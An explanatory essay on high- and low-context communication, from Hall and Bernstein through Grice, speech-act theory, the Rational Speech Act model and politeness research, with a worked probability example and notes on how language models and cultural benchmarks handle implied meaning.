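# High-Context and Low-Context Communication as a Challenge for Cross-Cultural AI Systems

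## What high-context and low-context communication mean

High-context communication leaves much of the meaning to the situation, the speakers' relationship or their shared knowledge. Low-context communication puts most of the meaning into words. In a high-context exchange, Kate might say "It's Thursday", and the other person in the house would understand that the recycling and rubbish bins have to go out to the street, since the truck empties them early on Friday morning. House guests who heard the same remark would not know what she meant.

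The story comes from *Why context counts* (University of Sydney, 2016), a review of a book by Edward T. Hall (1914–2009), the American anthropologist who named the two kinds of communication. The review also describes the manual that the household wrote for its house-sitters. The manual covers the spare light bulbs, the Wi-Fi, the garage door, the back gate lock and the bin nights, and it keeps getting longer because the sitters know none of what Kate can take for granted.

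Most later writers use the definition in Hall's *Beyond Culture* (1976), a book for general readers. In a high-context message, according to Hall, the listener finds most of the information "either in the physical context or internalized in the person", and very little is in the speaker's words. A low-context message is the reverse, because "the mass of the information is vested in the explicit code".

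In Hall's account, information can be in the explicit code, the physical setting or the people themselves. The explicit code is the words, roughly what a transcript would preserve. The setting includes the place, the hour, the objects in view and who else is in the room. People also carry what they have learned from earlier dealings with each other and from growing up in a particular group. Kate's house guest hears every word and is standing in the same kitchen on the same Thursday, but doesn't know that the truck comes on Friday and that this remark, in this house, is a reminder. Context here means everything besides the words that a listener uses to work out the meaning, including setting, relationship, shared knowledge and custom, so people can share a room without sharing much context.

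A high-context message therefore need not be vague. "It's Thursday" has an exact meaning for its intended recipient.

### The trade-off and the scale

*The Paradox of Culture* (Hall, 1971) expresses the relation between words and context as a formula, IC = M, in which information (I) in a context (C) yields meaning (M). The essay gives no way to measure I or C, so the formula is better read as shorthand for two propositions. The first is that nothing has meaning without context. Hall added that it is almost impossible to remove context from an event, because people supply some of their own when it is missing. The second is that the less meaning the context carries, the more the words have to carry.

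The first proposition explains why misunderstandings between groups can go unnoticed for so long. A listener who lacks the speaker's context usually fills the gap with whatever would be normal in their own group, and so takes away a different meaning without noticing. Kate's guests were an exception, because they knew they were puzzled.

The second proposition is the trade-off itself, that the less two people share, the more they must say. An example in *Understanding Cultural Differences*, which Hall wrote with his wife, Mildred Reed Hall, shows that how much people need to be told depends on what they already know and not only on their temperament. The Halls place the French well above Germans and Americans on the scale of context. Yet French businesspeople considering an enterprise new to them want to see everything. Annual reports and tax returns do not satisfy them, and they keep asking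 until they have enough to form their own picture. The Halls call this an apparent paradox. The trade-off explains it, since people who normally rely on extensive background knowledge have to build that knowledge first when they lack it.

According to the Halls, people who get too much explanation feel talked down to, and people who get too little feel mystified or left out. Within their own country, most people adjust how much they explain without thinking about it.

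Hall meant the two terms as ends of a continuum, with most communication somewhere between them. His examples come from near the ends, where the difference is easiest to see. His high-context examples are a couple who have lived together for 25 years and twins who grew up together. His low-context examples are two lawyers in a courtroom during a trial, politicians drafting legislation, a set of technical instructions, and a mathematician programming a computer. Even a trial mixes the two. Lawyers argue in full sentences for a record that strangers may read years later, but nobody explains why everyone stands when the judge comes in.

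### Settings and nations

Most of those examples are about relationships and occasions, and several would look much the same in any country. Hall also applied the distinction to institutions. In a note to the 1971 essay, he remarked that American science, bureaucracy and justice try to work without context because no one knows how to deal with it. He ranked physics and chemistry as lower in context than the study of living things, reasoning that a physicist can describe an event with few variables and leave out its surroundings, while a biologist who does that may miss what produced the result.

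*Beyond Culture* contrasts speech at home, where people shorten words and sentences and run them together, with the more exact speech of the classroom, the law and diplomacy. The same person may use both in a single day.

Hall's most explicit example of a culture with both high-context and low-context situations is Japan, which he classed as high-context overall. People there who leave a great deal unsaid with each other will at times switch to a pointedly low-context manner, which can baffle a foreigner who has prepared only for high-context communication. The Halls add that switching is itself a message, with a move toward high context suggesting warmth and a move toward low context suggesting distance. By their account, Japanese colleagues begin the working day using honorifics, the formal endings that speakers attach to names, and drop them as the day goes on if things are going well.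 In an American office, when a boss who normally uses a familiar form of address turns formal, the subordinate understands that something is wrong.

Hall also used the terms for whole nations, and this use has spread furthest. His high-context cultures include the Japanese, the Chinese and American Indians, and his low-context ones include Americans, Germans and Scandinavians. He based these placements on observation and on stories from people he worked with, not on surveys. In one story from the Halls, Japanese colleagues asked them at short notice to name suitable participants for a small conference. The Halls first wanted to know what the conference was about and what the participants would have to do, and their colleagues took this hesitation for obstruction. The Halls' explanation is that in Japan a gathering gets its standing from the presence of certain people, and the topic matters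 much less. That may well be right, but it is one side's account of one incident, and a busy organiser anywhere might have been irritated.

The national lists are the disputed part of Hall's legacy, and Kittler, Rygl and Mackinnon point out in *Beyond culture or beyond control* that they have also shifted over time. The German reference letter, an example from a consultancy's reference page, Global IQ's *Edward T. Hall's Four Cultural Dimensions in Cross-Cultural Studies*, shows the problem with national labels. Germany is the textbook low-context country, yet German employers must phrase every judgement in a departing employee's reference positively and express criticism through a system of graded formulas. A foreign manager may read warm praise where a German personnel officer reads a warning. This convention, a group's shared habit of expressing and reading a given intention, makes the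 letters extremely high-context for written prose.

### Where the terms come from

Hall first developed and presented the notion of high- and low-context communication in a paper for the American Anthropological Association's 1966 meeting in Pittsburgh, according to his note to the 1971 essay. Some accounts instead date the distinction to his first book, *The Silent Language* (1959), and others, including a reference article from the publisher EBSCO, date it to *Beyond Culture* (1976).

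Hall's 1959 book covers related subjects and contains raw material for the idea of context, but its index has no entry for the term. The index has long entries for time and space and a short one for "implicit-explicit culture". In one story, an American agriculturalist in Egypt asks a farmer, through an interpreter, how much he expects his field to yield. The farmer becomes angry, and the interpreter reports only that the farmer does not know. Hall explains that Arabs think anyone who tries to look into the future is slightly insane, so the farmer heard the question as an insult. This explanation is sweeping, and one farmer's anger is not enough evidence for it. Hall was still explaining such quarrels by rules about time, and had not yet begun to ask how much of a message is in the words.

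Hall was drawing the distinction between high-context and low-context communication in print by 1971, and *Beyond Culture* brought it to a wide public five years later. WorldCat's entry for *Beyond culture* (1989) shows that the first chapter, "The Paradox of Culture", shares its title with his earlier essay, and that "Contexts, High and Low" follows several chapters later.

The distinction is older than Hall's terms. Oliver (2016), in *From Class to Culture*, compares Hall with the British sociologist Basil Bernstein, who had been writing since the late 1950s about two ways of using language. People who can take each other's intentions for granted speak in what Bernstein called a "restricted code", with simpler sentences and a narrower vocabulary. Speakers using an "elaborated code" expect the listener to differ from them, so they spell out what they mean. Hall saw the close resemblance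 to his own categories. *Beyond Culture* cites a 1964 article by Bernstein and writes "HC" next to "restricted" and "LC" next to "elaborated". That article appeared in the leading American journal of anthropology two years before Hall's Pittsburgh paper, so Hall could have borrowed the idea, but Oliver leaves the question open.

Oliver focuses on what changed between Bernstein and Hall. Bernstein tied his codes to social class. He thought middle-class children usually grow up with both codes, while some working-class children have access only to the restricted one and are disadvantaged at school, where teachers reward the elaborated one. Hall said little about class, region or gender, and he routinely treated national borders as cultural borders, so a difference within one society became a difference between countries.

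### Why the distinction matters for language technology

Hall's choice of computer programming as a low-context extreme made sense in 1976, when a program had to contain every step because the machine could not fill in anything left out. Most people no longer deal with computers this way. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict what comes next, which lets it answer questions, translate and write. A prompt is the text that a user or developer gives the model to respond to. People write prompts in the same language they use with each other, and they leave things out in the same way.

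Hall places information in the words, the setting and the people, but only the words reliably reach a model. The setting reaches it if someone describes it, or if the system can take in images, sound or a record of earlier conversations. What people carry in their heads reaches it indirectly, through traces of shared custom in the training text. That text includes a great many refusals, invitations and condolences along with the replies they got, so a model can learn what a phrase usually does. The text also has far more English than Persian or Korean. A model given a bare sentence will still answer, mechanically supplying the missing context much as Hall said people do, and its answer may well fit a setting other than the user's.

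The word "context" causes some confusion because engineers also use it to mean the text a model has available when it answers. In Hall's scheme, most of that text belongs to the explicit code, which he contrasted with context.

The practical problem differs with the task. Suppose a Japanese client responds to a proposal by saying that it would be difficult, a common way to decline in Japanese business. A model summarising the correspondence may report that the client sees obstacles, and a word-for-word translation may lead the English reader to start working on them. A model drafting the reply has to choose how much to spell out, and it risks mystifying one reader and talking down to another, as the Halls described. Developers can try to improve how a model handles such cases through fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of chosen examples. They measure the effect with a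 benchmark, a fixed set of test items scored in a fixed way.

Anyone who builds such a benchmark has to decide whose reading of a remark counts as correct. Most studies use country or language as a proxy for culture, as Hall did, largely because native speakers of Korean or people who grew up in Iran are easier to recruit than members of a culture. These proxies are rough, since Spanish is spoken in both Madrid and Mexico City, and a national label hides the class differences that Bernstein studied. When a model scores well on implied meaning in Korean, its answers match those of the particular Koreans who wrote and checked the items, who may be students at one university.

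## How a listener works out what was meant

Whoever writes the answer key for such a benchmark has to decide what a speaker meant but did not state. People constantly make the same kind of judgment in conversation, without an answer key. Suppose a manager asks whether a report will be ready by 5 p.m., and a colleague replies, "It is possible."

The exchange comes from *Designing LLMs for cultural sensitivity* (Tenzer, Abidi and Feuerriegel, 2025), a study of how a language model translates workplace e-mail into Japanese. An American employee might answer that question with "No", while a Japanese colleague might signal hesitation with 可能です, literally "It is possible". A manager who goes by the English words alone will probably expect the report. The exchange is only an illustration and doesn't show how many Japanese office workers would choose that phrase.

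### Implicature

In *Logic and Conversation* (1975), the philosopher H. P. Grice observed that talk is usually a joint effort. People expect each other to contribute what the conversation needs at that point, an expectation he called the cooperative principle. He divided it into four groups of maxims: Quantity (giving as much information as the purpose requires), Quality (telling the truth and having evidence for it), Relation (being relevant) and Manner (being clear, brief and orderly).

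Speakers often break these maxims. Grice was interested in how listeners respond when a remark seems to break one. They look for a further thought that would make the remark cooperative, and they assume the speaker meant it. For example, a passer-by tells a driver who has run out of petrol that there is a garage round the corner. The remark is relevant only if the passer-by thinks the garage may be open and have petrol to sell, so the driver takes that to be part of the message. Grice used the term "implicature" for a meaning that a speaker conveys without stating it.

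One of his examples resembles the German reference letters, but the reader needs no code to understand it. A teacher recommends a former pupil for a philosophy job and writes only that the pupil's English is excellent and his attendance regular. The teacher knows the pupil and the job, so the teacher must have left out philosophy deliberately, most likely because the pupil is no good at it.

"It is possible" gives too little information to satisfy Quantity, because the manager wanted a yes or a no and finishing almost any report is possible until five o'clock has passed. Grice's method allows two explanations. The colleague may not know whether the report will be finished. In a similar example from Grice, someone planning a holiday asks where a friend lives and is told "Somewhere in the South of France". The speaker evidently doesn't know the town and won't guess, because guessing would violate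 Quality. Alternatively, the colleague may know that the report won't be finished and prefer not to say so. Grice mentioned "Be polite" as another maxim that people normally observe, and he thought it could also produce implicatures. English speakers rely on this when they turn down an invitation with "I have a lot of work to do", an example from Hota and Jokinen's *Implicature in Interaction* (2025).

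Grice did not offer a way to choose between such explanations. He accepted that where several would fit, the implicature itself is indeterminate.

### Indirect speech acts and common ground

The manager's question may also be an indirect speech act, an utterance whose purpose differs from its literal form. *Indirect speech acts* (1979), by the American philosopher John Searle, describes a class of them in which speakers mean what they say and also mean something more. Someone who says "I want you to do it" is stating a wish and, by stating it, making a request.

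In *Responding to Indirect Speech Acts* (1979), the psychologist Herbert Clark argues that the meanings of an indirect utterance form a chain. "This soup needs salt" is an assertion about the soup, and the request to pass the salt rests on that assertion. A cooperative reply has to deal with at least the last meaning in the chain. A person asked "Can you tell me what time it is?" can answer "It's six" without saying "Yes, I can", but "Yes, I can" alone is not enough.

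When a manager asks "Will the report be ready by 5 p.m.?", they are very likely also asking for it to be ready by then. The reply "It is possible" resembles "Yes, I can", but it answers the question only loosely and doesn't promise to meet the request. Someone who intended to deliver would normally say so, which gives the manager a reason for doubt that doesn't depend on anything specific to Japan.

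Common ground is what both parties know they share. Clark notes that for the remark about the soup to work as a request, the two people may have to share the knowledge that they are at dinner, that the speaker has just tasted the soup and that the salt is near the other person. Grice sets the same condition for what a listener draws on. Both people must know or assume that the words, the maxims, the context and the background knowledge are available to both of them.

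A fact is common ground only if the speaker and listener each know that the other knows it. Suppose the finance department announced at a morning meeting that its figures would not arrive until half past four. If the manager and the colleague were both there, the colleague can say "It is possible" and count on the manager to remember the announcement. If the manager only read about it in the minutes, and the colleague doesn't know that, the manager can still guess that the report will be late, but the colleague cannot have been counting on that guess. Kate's "It's Thursday" depended on common ground that her house guests didn't have.

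### The Rational Speech Act model

Grice's account explains the reasoning behind a listener's inferences but doesn't quantify it. Frank and Goodman (2012) quantified it in *Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games*, with the first version of what became the Rational Speech Act model. In the model, a listener asks why a speaker would choose these words over the others available and infers the meaning that best explains the choice.

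A later review, Goodman and Frank's *Pragmatic Language Interpretation as Probabilistic Inference* (2016), illustrates the idea with three faces. One has a hat and glasses, one has only glasses, and one has neither. A speaker can say either "My friend has glasses" or "My friend has a hat", and says the first. A listener who took the words literally would consider the two faces with glasses equally likely. But a speaker whose friend wore the hat would have been clearer saying "My friend has a hat", because only one face has one.

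In the simplest version of the model, speakers choose each sentence in proportion to how well it would guide a literal listener. "Hat" would lead that listener to the right face every time and "glasses" half the time, so a speaker whose friend wears both says "hat" two times in three and "glasses" one time in three. A speaker whose friend wears only glasses always says "glasses". A listener who hears "glasses", and had no prior preference between the two faces, should therefore give three-to-one odds that the friend has no hat. Goodman and Frank add that a speaker may care about saving effort, keeping to the topic or being kind, and that a listener can take these aims into account.

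The 2012 experiment used sets of simple objects and words such as "blue" and "circle". One group bet on which word a speaker would use for a given object. Another heard that the speaker had used a word they didn't know, so their bets showed which object people expect a speaker to mean when the word gives no clue. A third group heard the actual word and bet on the object. The second group's bets alone predicted the third's poorly, with a correlation of 0.19, where 1 is a perfect match. When Frank and Goodman combined those bets with the model's account of how speakers choose words, the correlation rose to 0.99. Easy cases accounted for some of this, and the correlation was 0.87 without the predictions of 0 and 100.

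All 745 of Frank and Goodman's participants were in the United States, and "blue" presumably meant the same to each of them. Applying the model across cultures takes one more term, for the convention that the speaker is following:

P(meaning | words, convention) ∝ P(words | meaning, convention) × P(meaning)

The left side is the probability of a meaning, given the words and the convention. The first term on the right is how often a speaker with that meaning in mind, following that convention, would use those words. The last term, the prior, is how likely the meaning was before anyone spoke. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The listener multiplies the two terms for every possible meaning, then divides each product by the total so that the probabilities add up to 100%.

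Listeners seem to need to account for politeness even when they share a language with the speaker. In *Minding the Politeness Gap in Cross-cultural Communication*, Machino, Hofer and colleagues (2025) asked 49 British and American participants to judge remarks such as "You've been very helpful". British participants took "quite" as weaker and "very" as stronger than Americans did. In a further experiment, a narrator described the help instead, which removed the need for politeness. The difference over "very" disappeared, but the difference over "quite" remained.

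Machino and colleagues then fitted versions of the Rational Speech Act model to the answers. Allowing the two countries to differ only in how much weight speakers give to politeness did not improve the fit. They conclude that British and American listeners differ both in the literal meanings they give these words and in how much effort they think it takes to add a modifier. The second half of that conclusion is less secure. They report two standard scores for comparing models. On one, the version in which everything differs by country does best. On the other, which penalises extra parameters more heavily, a version in which only "quite" differs does best, and the everything-differs version does slightly worse than one with no national differences. The best version on either score includes a national difference in "quite".

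### The reply in numbers

The numbers in this example are invented. Before the colleague answers, the manager thinks there is a 30% chance the report will not be ready. Under a direct convention, people say "It is possible" mainly when they expect to finish, while under an indirect convention it is a common way to avoid saying no.

| | Direct convention | Indirect convention |
|---|---|---|
| Share of those who mean no who say "It is possible" | 5% | 60% |
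| Share of those who mean yes who say it | 40% | 10% |
| Not ready, and says it (first row × 0.3) | 0.015 | 0.18 |
| Ready, and says it (second row × 0.7) | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| Says it at all | 0.295 | 0.25 |
| Probability of "not ready" after the reply | 5% | 72% |

The last row is the third row divided by the fifth. In both columns, the manager starts with a 30% probability that the report will be late and hears the same three words. Those words lower the probability to 5% under the direct convention and raise it to 72% under the indirect one. For simplicity, the example leaves out the colleague who really doesn't know.

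Now suppose the manager thinks the colleague is equally likely to follow either convention. The correct answer is then 36%, slightly less than 38.5%, the average of 5% and 72%.

A simple average ignores the evidence that the reply gives about the colleague's convention. Suppose the manager has 1,000 of these exchanges with direct colleagues and 1,000 with indirect ones, and that in each group 300 colleagues will not be ready and 700 will. Among the direct colleagues, 15 of the 300 and 280 of the 700 say "It is possible". Among the indirect colleagues, 180 of the 300 and 70 of the 700 say it. The manager hears the phrase 545 times in all, and the report is late in 195 of those cases, or 36%. Direct colleagues gave 295 of the 545 replies, so hearing the phrase is slight evidence that the colleague is direct, and the manager should raise the probability of that from 50% to 54%.

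The correction is small here because direct and indirect colleagues use the phrase about equally often. It would be large if direct speakers hardly ever used it. Suppose only 1% of direct speakers who mean no use the phrase, and 8% of those who mean yes do. A manager who was sure that the colleague was direct would still put the chance of a late report at 5%, because the ratio between those two percentages is the same as before. But only 59 out of 1,000 direct colleagues would now use the phrase, compared with 250 out of 1,000 indirect ones. A manager who was unsure should conclude that the colleague is probably indirect and that the chance of a late report is 59%.

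Goodman and Frank describe the general form of this step, in which a listener infers the kind of speaker and the meaning together. Other evidence about the speaker can be included in the same sum. *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (Miao, Zhu and Shwartz, 2026) gives a version for language models, in which the weights come from cultural cues earlier in the conversation, such as the name of a shop. A manager whose estimate remains at 36% might do better to ask what the speaker meant.

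### Three ways to misread the reply

A manager who assumes the wrong convention makes the largest error in this example, reading a 72% risk as a 5% one. Conversely, someone who has just taken a course on Japanese indirectness may look for hidden meaning in a plain-speaking colleague's words and prepare for a delay that is very unlikely.

A listener who knows the convention can still misjudge what was meant if their prior is wrong. Suppose the manager reads the phrase as an indirect speaker would but believes that this colleague almost never misses a deadline, and so starts with a 5% chance of a late report instead of 30%. After the same reply, the manager would put the chance at 24%. Degen (2023), in *The Rational Speech Act Framework*, gives an everyday example. "Alex ate some of the cookies" normally suggests that a few are left. If Alex is known for finishing every plate, a listener in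 the model still thinks it most likely that they are all gone.

The manager may also be missing a fact about the situation. If the news at the morning meeting that finance's figures are late raises the prior chance of a late report to 80%, a manager who is unsure about the convention should put the risk at 84% after hearing the reply. Even a manager who wrongly assumes the direct convention would put it at 33%, which is high enough to prompt a second look. Had they skipped the meeting, their estimates would be 36% and 5%. In the formula, missing the news resembles a wrong prior, but the colleague kept the reply short because the manager was supposed to know it. Other facts change how people word their replies. If a client is copied in on the e-mail, more of those who mean no will avoid saying it.

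These errors correspond roughly to mechanisms in Abbaschian's *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (2026), including taking an utterance for the wrong kind of act, inferring from different background assumptions, and overestimating what the other person shares. Abbaschian also cites research showing that people in conversation stop to clear something up about once every 1.4 minutes. This corrects most misreadings, but e-mail gives people far fewer chances to catch them.

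### Whether listeners really calculate

Listeners don't consciously multiply probabilities, and the main objection to the model is that they may not do so unconsciously either. They may simply have learned that certain phrases have certain uses.

Clark's examples give the objection some support. "Can you pass the salt?" is an ordinary request. "Is it the case that you are currently able to pass the salt?" means the same thing, but nobody would make the request that way. A listener who reasoned only from what the question means should treat the two alike. Grice thought that an implicature that listeners work out from a remark's content should usually survive a change of wording. This suggests a test for the colleague's reply, "It is possible." If "There is a chance" or "That could be done" would convey the same refusal, the manager can work it out by reasoning. If only the original wording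 conveys it, the reply is a formula that the manager has to have learned.

Goodman and Frank answer that the model describes the problem a listener solves and the conclusion a sensible listener would reach, but leaves open the listener's mental process. On this view, a learned formula is a quick way to reach the same conclusion. Grice, too, allowed that people may grasp an implicature intuitively, as long as an argument could replace the intuition, and he thought an implicature could become conventional.

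Listeners also have to work out when a formula applies. "Is Julia at home?" is usually a request when it comes from a caller on the telephone, but may be only a question from a neighbour at the door. Clark had an assistant telephone 950 local merchants with ordinary requests for information, and the results supported the idea that people use several sources of information to judge whether a caller means the literal question seriously. Listeners can still respond to the literal meaning when they recognise a request. In a study that Clark cites, 61 students heard "Can you tell me the time?" or a close variant, and 31 of them answered both the question and the request, with replies like "Yes, it's six". Some may have said "yes" to be polite, but they could answer that way only if they had also understood the literal question.

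Under this defence, any mental shortcut that gives the right answer counts in the model's favour, so only people's answers can test it, and the results are mixed. Degen reports preliminary evidence that prior beliefs affect how people understand "some" less than the model predicts, as one would expect if listeners rely partly on habit. In several experiments that Goodman and Frank review, participants did no better than chance when a puzzle required more rounds of "she thinks that I think" than the basic model contains, though in a later study about 15% managed more rounds. Mayn studies such differences between people, and how listeners adjust to a speaker's ability, in a doctoral dissertation. The model is better supported as a standard for locating a mistake than as a description of what a particular manager is thinking.

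Even a listener who did calculate would first need learned habits. In the table, 60% of indirect speakers say "It is possible" when they mean no. That figure does not follow from the meaning of the words or from any maxim, and the manager can only get a figure like it from experience of how such colleagues talk.

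## How context differs from indirectness, politeness, collectivism and grammar

A colleague who answers "It is possible" to avoid saying no is being indirect, and probably polite. If the colleague is Japanese, a management textbook may add that Japan is a collectivist society, and a linguist may add that Japanese sentences often have no "I" or "you". Many writers and some AI developers treat some or all of this as part of high-context communication. *CALM* (Shen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model that writes itself a cultural instruction before it answers. The instruction may stress indirectness and deference in high-context or hierarchical settings, and clarity and self-assertion in low-context or egalitarian ones.

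How much a speaker leaves unsaid, how directly they ask for something and how much deference they show are separate choices. A Korean employee may ask a manager for something in a direct sentence with respectful verb endings, and two old friends in Texas may leave nearly everything unsaid without showing deference. Hall's definition covers only whether the meaning is in the words or outside them.

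### Indirectness

Linguists have studied indirectness, the gap between an utterance's literal form and its purpose, mainly through requests, often with the scale of the Cross-Cultural Speech Act Realization Project, a comparison of how speakers of different languages make requests and apologies. Blum-Kulka and Olshtain (1984), in *Requests and apologies*, described its theory and methods while the work was still going on. Its scale has three main levels: direct, conventionally indirect and non-conventionally indirect, which covers hints. Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Read the Room, Read the Image*, split the hints into strong and mild, and phrased one request at each of the four levels:

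- Direct: "Open the window."
- Conventionally indirect: "Can you open the window?"
- Strong hint: "I wish we had some fresh air."
- Mild hint: "The air feels stuffy."

A strong hint mentions something connected with the action, here the fresh air, so the listener can infer the request in one step. A mild hint mentions nothing connected with the action, so the listener needs at least two steps, inferring first that the speaker dislikes the stuffiness and then that opening a window would relieve it.

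Hints are both indirect and high-context in Hall's sense, because a listener can act on "The air feels stuffy" only by considering the room, the window and what the speaker probably wants. "Can you open the window?" is a familiar formula, like "Can you pass the salt?", so listeners hardly need the situation to understand it. In *Indirectness and Politeness in Requests*, Blum-Kulka (1987) asked native speakers of Hebrew and English to rate the directness of such requests in context. Both groups placed them much closer to the direct end of the scale, with averages of 3.0 in Hebrew and 2.7 in English.

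Less standard phrases depend more on the situation. Ruytenbeek's handbook article *Indirectness* describes a 1979 experiment by the psychologist Raymond Gibbs. People read "Must you open the window?" and then judged whether another sentence meant the same. With no story beforehand, they judged the literal paraphrase, "Need you open the window?", more quickly. After a story that led up to the request, they judged "Do not open the window" more quickly.

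A sentence can also be direct and depend heavily on context. "Put it back where it was" is a direct order, but the listener can obey it only if they know what "it" is and where it was.

A test by Kim and colleagues bears on how much context each level of indirectness needs. Models saw a picture and a remark, then picked the speaker's purpose from four options. In English, they averaged 80% for conventional requests, 85% for strong hints and 45% for mild hints. In Korean, they averaged 77%, 58% and 50%. The English scores do not fall steadily as indirectness rises, but the test has only 102 items across both languages, so a few items can shift an average.

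The researchers then shuffled the pictures so that each remark came with an unrelated one. The accuracy of Google's Gemini 3 fell from 93% to 80% in English and from 88% to 81% in Korean. Such drops show that the picture helps. Kim and colleagues take them as proof that the task requires the picture, but the model still got most answers right with the wrong one, so the remarks and answer options must have revealed a good deal about the correct choice.

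More generally, Ruytenbeek objects that researchers seldom explain why such scales rank one phrase above another. In a scale for complaints, two linguists ranked "You have ruined my blouse" as more indirect than "You are really mean", although only the first sentence names the problem. The ranking seems to reflect how much each remark would hurt, which is a matter of politeness.

### Politeness

Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson, whose 1987 book is the standard theory of politeness, explain it through face, the public self-image that people try to protect for themselves and others. Positive face is the wish for approval, and negative face is the wish to act without being imposed on. An order threatens the listener's negative face, while "You did a terrible presentation" threatens their positive face.

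Brown and Levinson approximate the weight of a face threat by adding the social distance between the two people, the listener's power over the speaker, and how serious the imposition is in that culture. Borrowing a pen from a friend scores low on all three, while asking a new head of department to rewrite a report over the weekend scores high. As the weight grows, speakers move from plain wording to softened wording, then to a hint, and at the extreme they don't raise the matter at all.

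Hints again link to Hall, since they leave the request to the context and let both people act as if nobody had asked. But people also hint for other reasons. Ruytenbeek mentions bribery, where people hint so that they can deny the offer later. Friends may hint because being understood without explanation makes them feel closer. Hints can even be impolite, as when a host looks pointedly at the clock while a guest is talking. More hinting does not make a request more polite, either. Blum-Kulka concluded from experiments in Hebrew and English that indirectness and politeness are not parallel, and argues that politeness includes being clear, since an obscure request gives the listener extra work.

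Politeness also tends to lengthen a message, whereas Hall's high-context message has few words. In Brown and Levinson's account, a speaker can apologise for an imposition by admitting it, showing reluctance, giving overwhelming reasons and begging forgiveness, each of which adds a sentence or two. The repeated offers and refusals of taarof, the Persian system of ritual courtesy, also add words. Length is only a rough guide to context, though, because a supplier can write three paragraphs of thanks and regret without stating that the answer is no. The courtesy in that letter is explicit but the reader must infer the refusal, so labelling the whole letter high-context or low-context would mislead.

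### Rank and honorifics

The linguists Yoshiko Matsumoto and Sachiko Ide objected that face theory does not fit Japanese. Pizziconi's *Re-examining Politeness, Face and the Japanese Language* sets out their case and contests it. Matsumoto's most telling example is "Today is Saturday". The remark threatens nobody's face, but a Japanese speaker still has to choose a form to suit the listener: *kyoo wa doyoobi da*, *kyoo wa doyoobi desu* or *kyoo wa doyoobi degozaimasu*, which range from casual to very formal.

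Ide calls this *wakimae*, or discernment, which means choosing a form that suits the ranks and roles of the people involved. She contrasts it with volition, the deliberate tact that Brown and Levinson describe. Matsumoto went further, arguing that the wish to keep others off one's own territory, which is central to negative face, is alien to Japanese.

A direct request can be polite if deference follows rank. *Mado o akete kudasai*, "Please open the window", is grammatically an imperative, but its auxiliary verb, *kudasai*, is honorific. In Korean, 틀어 and 트세요 are both commands to turn something on, but 트세요 has an honorific ending. Whether that is polite enough depends on the listener. For *The role of linguistic indirectness and honorifics in achieving linguistic politeness*, Byon asked 50 native speakers of Korean to write the requests they would make in given situations. They adjusted honorifics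 and directness together, and Byon found no direct link between indirectness and politeness.

Pizziconi's reply focuses on the greeting *doozo yoroshiku onegai shimasu*, literally "please treat me favourably", which Matsumoto used as evidence. Matsumoto considered it both an imposition and polite, a combination that face theory should rule out. Pizziconi points out that speakers can use its humble verb form only for acts that do the listener no harm. A student can use the form to offer to write out the class's e-mail addresses for a teacher, but it sounds odd in an offer to write an essay. The word *doozo* also fits offers better than requests. *Sumimasen ga, mado o akete kudasai* is a request to open the window, while *doozo, mado o akete kudasai* gives permission to open it. On this reading, the greeting flatters the listener as someone with favours to give, and so serves positive face.

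The argument about the greeting is persuasive, but it doesn't solve the problem of "Today is Saturday". Pizziconi accepts that Japanese speakers use honorifics where there is no threat to face, and argues that cultures differ in what counts as losing face and how openly people must attend to face.

Rank does not determine every choice of honorific either. *Indexicality and honorific speech level choice in Korean* (2005), a study of about eight hours of natural speech, shows that speakers often switch between two honorific endings while talking to the same person. Yoon argues in *Korean honorifics beyond politeness markers* that speakers sometimes choose honorifics to present themselves in a certain way. This fits the Halls' story of Japanese colleagues who drop their honorifics as a good day goes on.

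### Collectivism

Oyserman, Coon and Kemmelmeier (2002), in *Rethinking Individualism and Collectivism*, define the core of collectivism as the assumption that groups bind people and oblige them to each other. Individualism starts from the assumption that people are independent. The usual argument linking collectivism to Hall's idea is that people in collectivist countries belong to close-knit groups, whose members share more knowledge and so need to say less. By this argument, collectivist countries should be high-context.

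The premise that high-context countries are collectivist is weaker than its popularity suggests. Oyserman and colleagues combined the results of 83 studies that measured individualism, collectivism or both. European Americans were less collectivist than other groups overall, but not less collectivist than Japanese or Koreans, who are standard examples of high-context communicators. Among the Asian groups, only the Chinese differed greatly from European Americans on both measures. This evidence is limited because most studies compared groups of students, and people who rate themselves may be comparing themselves with their compatriots. Still, explaining Japanese communication by Japanese collectivism requires better evidence that the Japanese are collectivist.

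The next premise links duty to a group with shared knowledge, but a person can owe a great deal to a clan or a large employer and know little about most of its members. The psychologist Harry Triandis offers some support for the link. He holds that people in collectivist cultures belong to a few general groups, while people in individualist cultures belong to many specific ones. Someone who works, worships and eats with the same people shares a wide range of background with them. Members of a chess club share a narrow range, but may need very few words to discuss an endgame. This suggests that the cultures differ in which topics people can leave unsaid, but not necessarily in how much they leave unsaid.

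The strongest part of the argument is Hall's own trade-off, that people who share more knowledge can say less. But the trade-off applies to particular people, and Triandis also holds that collectivist cultures draw sharper lines between insiders and outsiders. Outsiders share less knowledge, so people should be more explicit with them. In the stock example of high-context communication, a Japanese client tells a foreign supplier that something would be difficult, to refuse a request. The supplier is an outsider, so shared knowledge can't explain the refusal, but a convention for refusing or a wish to avoid open conflict might.

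In *The Influence of Cultural Individualism-Collectivism, Self Construals, and Individual Values*, William Gudykunst, Yuko Matsumoto and colleagues (1996) describe high-context speakers as hiding their true intentions to preserve harmony within the group. That explains why people might be indirect, but it has little to do with how much context they share. They also describe Grice's maxims as characteristic of low-context communication only. In Grice's account, though, a listener finds the unstated meaning by assuming that the remark is relevant. Someone who hears "It's Thursday" and takes out the bins relies on that assumption.

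Their study found that people's own values and views of themselves predicted their communication style better than their country's collectivism did. People who saw themselves as interdependent used more high-context communication. This link may be partly true by definition, because the idea of an interdependent self they adopt includes being indirect and inferring what other people are thinking.

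Collectivism and high-context communication don't always occur together. A monastery with a written rule for meals, work and prayer binds its members tightly but states their duties explicitly. Hall's couple of 25 years could live in an individualist country and still need only half a sentence to understand each other.

### Grammar

Japanese speakers regularly leave out pronouns that English requires. A shopkeeper who has kept a customer waiting can say *omatase shimashita*, roughly "kept waiting", where an English speaker would have to say who kept whom waiting. *Iku*, "go", can mean "I'm going" or "she's going", and the listener works out which from the conversation. In this respect the sentence depends on context, as in Hall's definition, but the speaker may not be hinting at anything, and even very blunt people speak this way. Listeners also usually fill in a missing "I" without noticing,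 whereas they may miss an unstated refusal, which can lose a company a contract.

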